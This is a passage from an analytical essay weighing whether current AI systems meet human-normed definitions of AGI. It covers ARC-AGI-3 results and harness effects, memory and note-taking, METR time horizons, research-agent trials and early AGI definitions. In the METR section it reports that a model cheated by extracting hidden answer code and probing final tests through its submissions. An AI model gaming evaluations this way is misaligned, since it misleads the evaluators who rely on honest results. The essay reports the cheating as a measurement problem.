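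Comparison with human impairment can therefore excuse a particular gap, but it can't excuse every gap at once by citing someone with amnesia for the missing memory, a blind person for the poor vision and a deaf person for the poor hearing. Requiring a machine to match a composite of experts is unfair because no such person exists, and excusing it by comparison with a composite of patients is too lenient for the same reason. A fair comparison sets the machine's whole profile against that of one person we would consider generally intelligent. Even if we excuse GPT-5's results for memory storage, hearing and speed, a person with the rest of its profile would have to get by with 4 out of 10 each for working memory, retrieval and vision.

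## Learning unfamiliar tasks and retaining what was learned

Many researchers consider learning the most important capacity, because a system that learns well could in principle acquire most of the others. It also has to retain what it learns, or it will have to learn the same skills again. That makes GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage more serious than its low score for speed.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

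François Chollet, the AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, made the best-known argument for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at a particular task. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can produce almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played it every week for twenty years and the other learned it last night. The newcomer has given much better evidence of being a fast learner.

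In simplified form, Chollet's measure for a single task is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the parts of the solution that the system had before it started. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what it practised on. The formula averages over many tasks to give the system's intelligence for that range of tasks. Chollet defined all three terms by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. No general method can calculate that length, so test designers can use the formula as a guide but can't calculate a score from it.

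ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This human-normed definition uses a single capacity, learning, which Burnell and colleagues list as one of ten faculties. A machine built with every common human skill but unable to learn another would do well in most of the ten faculties but would not meet ARC Prize's definition.

### Games without instructions

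ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar computer games to test learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to rely only on knowledge nearly everyone has, such as how objects move and collide. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

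A system's score on a level depends on how many moves it makes compared with people:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating people so that one lucky shortcut can't inflate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67 per cent.

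The score counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can reason for any length of time without losing marks. This scoring method fits Chollet's idea quite well, because moves are a rough measure of experience, but it ignores the amount of computation used for reasoning, which can be large.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves taken by the people who completed it.

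The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it means that some people solved each game, not that any one person had to solve them all. The baseline for each level also excludes anyone who got stuck on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its own model had just done badly, but an average well below 100 is to be expected when the baseline leaves out everyone who failed.

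### From half a per cent to a perfect score

In March 2026, the leading models could hardly play these games, but by November several had nearly perfect scores. The table shows results on private games, which developers can't see in advance.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
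| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the benchmark's paper. The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to test that model at only one reasoning setting. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the harness. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches the adapter result, so the October and November scores are probably adapter results too.

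The earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. When ARC Prize announced a score of 1.5 per cent in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it said it had rewritten its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have raised their scores, but it seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of the rise.

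The people who built the test were surprised by Astra's efficiency, because they had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally needs about as few moves as people do. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, described this in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

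Astra was much more expensive than a person, however. Its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and its best run with the adapter cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. This doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, because he measures the experience a learner needs, not its running costs.

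Some models have made little progress. On 5 November, the model Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55 per cent, although it scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of puzzles from 2019. In those puzzles, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The ARC-AGI-3 designers suspect that recent models have seen enormous numbers of similar puzzles in training. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, it used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

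The same could happen to ARC-AGI-3. A developer could study the 25 public games, generate thousands of imitations and train a model on them. To make this less useful, the designers built private games that are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders still cannot tell from a score alone how much a company trained its model on similar games.

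### What the adapter preserves

Current models usually reason in hidden text before they give a visible reply. ARC Prize describes its standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The harness keeps any notes a model puts in its replies, but OpenAI found in July that it discarded the hidden reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

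The adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the conversation becomes too long.

Turning on both of these features had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's tests, and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that its official scores used a standard setup to make comparisons between models fair. From September, ARC Prize reported both kinds of result.

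ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the 97.1 per cent score reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. This objection is much weaker against Astra's adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

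The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people than the standard harness does. A human player remembers from one move to the next what they were trying to do, whereas the standard harness is like wiping the player's memory after each move and leaving only a notepad. The adapter slightly favors the model, since people can't recall their last ten minutes of thinking word for word, and ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad.

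On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning turned off but only 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting, which suggests that the discarded reasoning matters a lot. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. With hidden reasoning turned off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

How much the choice of harness affects the verdict depends on which humans Astra is compared with. Astra meets ARC Prize's human baseline with the adapter but falls well short without it. It probably outperforms the average tester either way, since its score of 62.7 per cent is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for people, even though Astra played the harder private games.

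### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said when it released ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's results, that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a small, fixed format, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal that a player can reach. Work outside the test is usually less clearly defined. A new manager at a failing restaurant has to decide what counts as success, try changes whose effects may take months to appear, and deal with how staff react to them.

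ARC Prize's definition requires the ability to learn *any* skill a human can, and no set of puzzle games could establish that. ARC Prize had announced this limitation before anyone passed, which counters the possible objection that it would never accept a positive result because it plans harder tests as soon as models pass the old ones. The results still refute a narrower claim that many people made in 2025 and early 2026, that language models couldn't learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions.

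The games also test learning only over a short period. ARC Prize gave human players at most 30 minutes, and nobody checks whether people or AI systems remember the rules a week later.

### Weights, context and notes

A system built around a language model can keep new information in its weights (parameters), in its context, or in an external store that the harness can search, such as a set of files or a database.

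Changing a model's weights is closest to what people usually mean by learning. The model can use the new knowledge without searching for it, and that knowledge can affect everything the model does. But the same weights also hold its old knowledge, and new training can damage it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after they retrained all its weights, and by 71 per cent after they trained a small add-on instead. When they updated only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as many of them and its score fell by 11 per cent.

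In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote out some of its implications and then trained on them. Without the passage in view, it answered 47.0 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 32.7 per cent before training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as the model trained on further passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

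Both experiments used small models and measured factual recall, so they are weak evidence about whether a leading system could learn a job this way. They do help explain why companies don't normally update a model's weights after every conversation.

Keeping material in the context avoids this risk because nothing in the model changes. It also works quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. But the context has a limited length, and a summary that replaces older text may leave out something needed later. Even when all the text is there, a model may fail to use it. *LongMemEval*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Di Wu and colleagues, tested systems with 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Some questions required combining several conversations, and others depended on a fact that had since changed. Commercial assistants and models with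 long contexts were about 30 per cent less accurate when they had to find the answers in these histories. Those systems are now old, and current ones probably do better.

An external store can hold far more and can last indefinitely. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that played the public games and wrote manuals for them. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 per cent using those manuals. Bedi works for a company that sells agent software, and ARC Prize doesn't accept public-set scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. Still, the result shows that written notes can preserve nearly everything a player needs to know about a game of this kind. It doesn't show that Gemini 3.7 Flash learns efficiently, because another model had done the exploring and the manuals were, in Chollet's terms, priors.

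Notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to tell that a client is unhappy before they complain. The system also has to write down the right things, look them up when they matter and act on them.

Direct evidence about learning over weeks is scarce. The most informative case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The full history was too long for the model's context, so it kept notes on things like the shop's cash balance. When an employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. A human shopkeeper might also have given in to customers who wanted a discount, but would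 probably have remembered deciding to end them.

Anthropic later reported that the shop largely stopped losing money in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools, including a customer database. Because the models and tools changed together, the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Nobody gave a person the same job for comparison, so for work lasting weeks there is no human baseline like ARC-AGI-3's and no percentage to compare with Astra's.

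### Is the candidate the model or the system?

If a model forgets everything at the end of a conversation but its harness saves good notes, whether the AI can remember last week depends on whether "the AI" means the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, and they add that testers may not be able to separate the model from the other components. They also note that the human brain has modules with different functions, and nobody insists on testing one of them alone.

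They avoid specifying a mechanism for memory. They care about how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately, so a store of notes could count. But they want an AGI to retain new knowledge and skills over time, and they don't think learning within a single conversation is enough.

They worry that a better harness, like a calculator, would make the same model look more intelligent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this complaint about Astra. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter, 34 points more than on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models used different harnesses.

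Comparing both models under both conditions gives a better idea of what each part contributed:

| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (private games); 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (private games) | 99.9% (private games) |

The harness made a large difference to both models. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower than Astra on easier games, with much the same harness features, so the harness can't be doing the work for whichever model uses it. Its role is closer to letting a model keep its earlier work, which helps a model that was making progress and does little for one that wasn't.

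Hendrycks and colleagues, who turn off external tools for their storage tests, think that relying on notes hides a missing ability. Part of their claim is a prediction that notes will fail where memory would succeed, which a tester could check by asking about something that seemed unimportant at the time, such as which visitor arrived late last Tuesday. Someone who was there may well remember, but a system that relies on notes can answer only if it wrote the fact down or kept a complete record. If the system answered many such questions correctly and could also retain skills, it would be harder to say what ability it lacked.

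### A person with a notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he wrote.

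Hendrycks and colleagues test what an AI system can remember without external aids, while Burnell and colleagues come closer to testing what it can do with them. Which approach is right depends on the purpose of the test. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, relies on a notebook to remember things. A neurologist trying to find out what is wrong with his brain should take the notebook away, but a friend who wants to know whether he can get to the museum on his own should let him keep it.

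Under the friend's test, notes that a system writes for itself, in a store that comes with the product, resemble Otto's notebook. Bedi's manuals are more like a guidebook that somebody else wrote for Otto. The harness also has to stay the same across tests. A company that tested memory with one harness and reasoning with another would be describing two systems, and could not credit either with both results.

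Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the machine, so if a system relies on notes, the human sample would get notebooks too. Notebooks would improve people's results, particularly over several weeks, so the system would have to meet a higher standard than unaided human memory.

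## Reliability over long work and errors people would not make

A system that keeps good notes can still fail at a job lasting weeks, because long work gives it many chances to go wrong. Some critics conclude that a system which usually succeeds but fails unpredictably lacks human-level competence. Suppose an accountant gets 95 tax returns in 100 right, and all five of her mistakes involve foreign income. Her firm can pass those cases to a specialist. If a machine also gets 95 right but its mistakes could be in any return, even that of someone with one job and no savings, the firm has to check all 100.

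This is a good argument that the machine needs more supervision. It doesn't yet show that the machine falls below a human-normed bar, because the accountant makes just as many mistakes and odd errors alone don't disprove general intelligence. To show that the machine falls below the bar, a critic needs to know how often people fail at the same tasks, and many of the best-known figures on AI reliability don't include this.

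### The time horizon

The most widely cited measure of how well AI systems handle long work is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
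2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

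horizon at *p* = *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), a factor that is always less than 1.

The most recent pair of values from this set of tasks belongs to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Its 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours on the chart reproduced by Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These values imply that β is about 1, which gives a rough idea of what stricter requirements would do:

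| Required success rate | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

One would expect this steep fall if a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a long task. If every hour of work carried the same risk of such a mistake, a system that completed half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of 5-hour ones, which is close to the measured value.

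However, failures are not entirely random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, someone who had tried GPT-5 a few times would know what to expect, but a user trying a new task only once would not.

### No human failure rate

METR's time horizon doesn't compare an agent's success rate with people's, as a human-normed definition requires, because it uses only the times of people who succeeded. An agent that succeeded half the time on a 16-hour task would match professionals if half of those who attempted it also failed, but would be far behind if nearly all of them succeeded, and its time horizon would be the same in both cases.

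The people were also specialists, with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They were new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, not to someone who already knows the code. The human times for long tasks are mostly estimates; in January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay on Gary Marcus's newsletter, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long they take people and a model's ability by 50 per cent success. The 50 per cent threshold is defensible because the curve is easiest to estimate there, but it should not be read as a standard of competence, since a person who failed at a job half the time would not be considered competent at it.

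### The ceiling and the cheating

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, because it has too few tasks that the newest models can't do. The uncertainty was already large below that level. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

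In June, METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

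| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging what a user can rely on, since an examiner would also fail a student who stole the answers. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly.

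### From tidy tasks to real ones

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work, in which people deal with colleagues, limited resources and mistakes they can't undo. METR largely agrees about the tasks, and reports that agents do worse on messier ones and much worse when people judge the whole result.

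Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from the benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

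Part of that gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. Someone who knows a field well may finish a task up to ten times faster than the kind of person METR times, so a task that a company counts as 16 minutes might take a METR contractor more than two hours. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. Neither company's figure measures how often a human colleague would have satisfied the same request on the first attempt.

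Epoch AI, a research organisation, came closer to a direct comparison by giving six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is a human standard, but a demanding one, because Epoch employs specialists.

METR has also added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is better evidence that the models fall short of people,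 because people did the same task.

### Research without a set answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. It used the main questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

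An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each of two questions and write a paper on it. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus rented processors and web access. The original authors graded the two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did much better at the engineering than at the research. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first research ideas were reasonable and similar to the authors' own. But the agents rejected these ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about why nothing had worked.

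Some of the other mistakes are harder to imagine a capable person making:

- One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.
- The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they mostly responded by adding caveats.
- Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Both exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected the papers without review.

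Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and the model failed in much the same way. It managed its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in this kind of research.

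The study also can't show how often people would fail. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that researchers had already spent months answering well, so they had no failed human projects to compare with. Human reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. That inconsistency probably didn't change the verdicts on these two papers, because both graders were confident and many of their objections matched those of the AI reviewers.

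Most well-educated adults couldn't write a NeurIPS paper in six days either. The rejections are evidence against expert-level ability in AI research, but weak evidence about whether a system meets a standard set by the median adult. The page limit and the unspent budget are more relevant to that standard, because following a written limit and keeping track of time don't require expert training.

Another METR experiment does include some information about human failure. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and two of the most active told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each one per cent gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about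 1 and 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent, more than even the better models achieved.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, describes a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. They allowed some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

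| Expected of | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

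The first two rows contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last row to reach eight. Hardly anyone could do that. Even the first row is harder than its label suggests, because Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should be as good as those in the *New York Times*. Eight successes would be impressive, but a system could fall short and still match a well-educated adult.

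At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do four of the ten tasks. Nobody seems to have published a full check of all ten since. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 suggest progress on the video-game task, though those games are turn-based and visually simple. The judges do not have to decide until after the end of 2027.

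### Invented facts and small changes

Two of these tasks depend on not making things up. No single hallucination rate describes current systems, because the rate depends on how obscure the questions are, whether the system can search, and whether it may decline to answer. GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was not below 5 per cent without a search engine, but this result covers only one 2025 model under one set of conditions.

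Checking can also make a system more reliable than its parts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a copy of the model working on part of the project, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to check the subagents' work and caught all five before the final draft.

People also misremember things and state them confidently. A fair human baseline would come from asking adults the same questions as the models, from memory, letting them say "I don't know", and counting the confident wrong answers. Nobody seems to have done this with a representative sample, so even an exact hallucination rate for the newest models wouldn't show whether they make these errors more or less often than people do.

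There is a little evidence about how people handle small changes of input. In a pilot with eighteen people, Haznitrama and colleagues changed only the answer format of their text puzzles. People scored almost the same in both formats, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from above the human average to below it. GPT-5 didn't share this weakness. Both models date from 2025, and a test of current ones would need far more people.

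### What productivity figures can show

Critics also cite economic evidence, such as Acemoglu's low estimate of productivity gains and the small share of firms that report meaningful returns. They argue that if AI matched human workers, the effects should be obvious by now.

Slow adoption is weak evidence about ability, because a firm has to trust a system before it will use it. *AI can do the work* suggests that a lack of trust may hold companies back even where the system is good enough. A firm might turn down a capable applicant whose references it couldn't check. Unreliability also helps explain the caution. A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50 per cent success rate is very useful to a developer who reviews every result but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer, and puts the threshold for unsupervised commercial use between 95 and 99.9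 per cent. But the threshold for a given job depends on how serious a mistake would be, and some human workers wouldn't reach it either.

Recent evidence from AI research points to larger gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate by October 2026. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

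In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model was a better assistant, but it doesn't show whether either model could replace the person, because both groups consisted of people working with a model. Anthropic staff also told METR that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work.

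## What earlier definitions of AGI required

Researchers have published definitions of AGI since 1997, and those definitions agree on very little. People who want an AI system to be reliable over weeks of work, or to keep what it learns, before they call it AGI are often accused of raising the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that Chen and colleagues' claim about AGI depends on redefining the term. Both accusations assume that the term already had a settled meaning.

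### Two origins of the term

The first known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that fully automated weapons production could set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and able to do the thinking in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that the systems did not have to be "conscious" or have any other ability their work didn't require.

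When Burnell and colleagues quote this definition, they leave out the words "industrial or military", which makes Gubrud sound more interested in the mind than he was. He was worried about machines replacing people in factories and armies.

Gubrud's paper had little effect on AI researchers. Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg, one of their co-authors, independently came up with the term AGI in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the group had already considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" as titles. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the term first.

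In the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, required AGI systems to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". The systems also had to solve varied, complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

This definition doesn't mention people. A system much less able than an ordinary adult could satisfy it, provided that it could learn and had some control over itself. Goertzel still sees nothing special about the human level, which he described to Musser in September 2026 as "an arbitrary point".

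### A formula with no human bar

Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on a different text from 2007. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

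Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a person or a machine. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
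- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
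- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, which an examiner would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

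A simplified example with only two environments shows how the formula works. One is a game of finding which of two buttons gives a reward, with a complexity of 3 bits. The other is chess, with a complexity of 10 bits (far too low for real chess). A chess specialist gets a reward of 0.9 at chess and nothing at the button game, so its score is 0.9 / 1,024, or about 0.0009. A simple learner gets 0.5 at the button game and nothing at chess, so its score is 0.5 / 8, or about 0.06, roughly 70 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions have been rewarded.

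The formula gives every agent a number but sets no pass mark. Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided a relative measure like IQ, because some machines might be vastly better than others and the comparison group would keep changing. Requiring a machine's Υ to be at least as high as an ordinary adult's would add a human standard, but that would be a new definition. Nobody could apply it exactly, because K, like the program lengths in Chollet's measure, cannot be computed in general.

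The weights also depend on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, so two reasonable choices of computer could rank the same two agents differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale therefore applies here too.

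### Jobs and economic value

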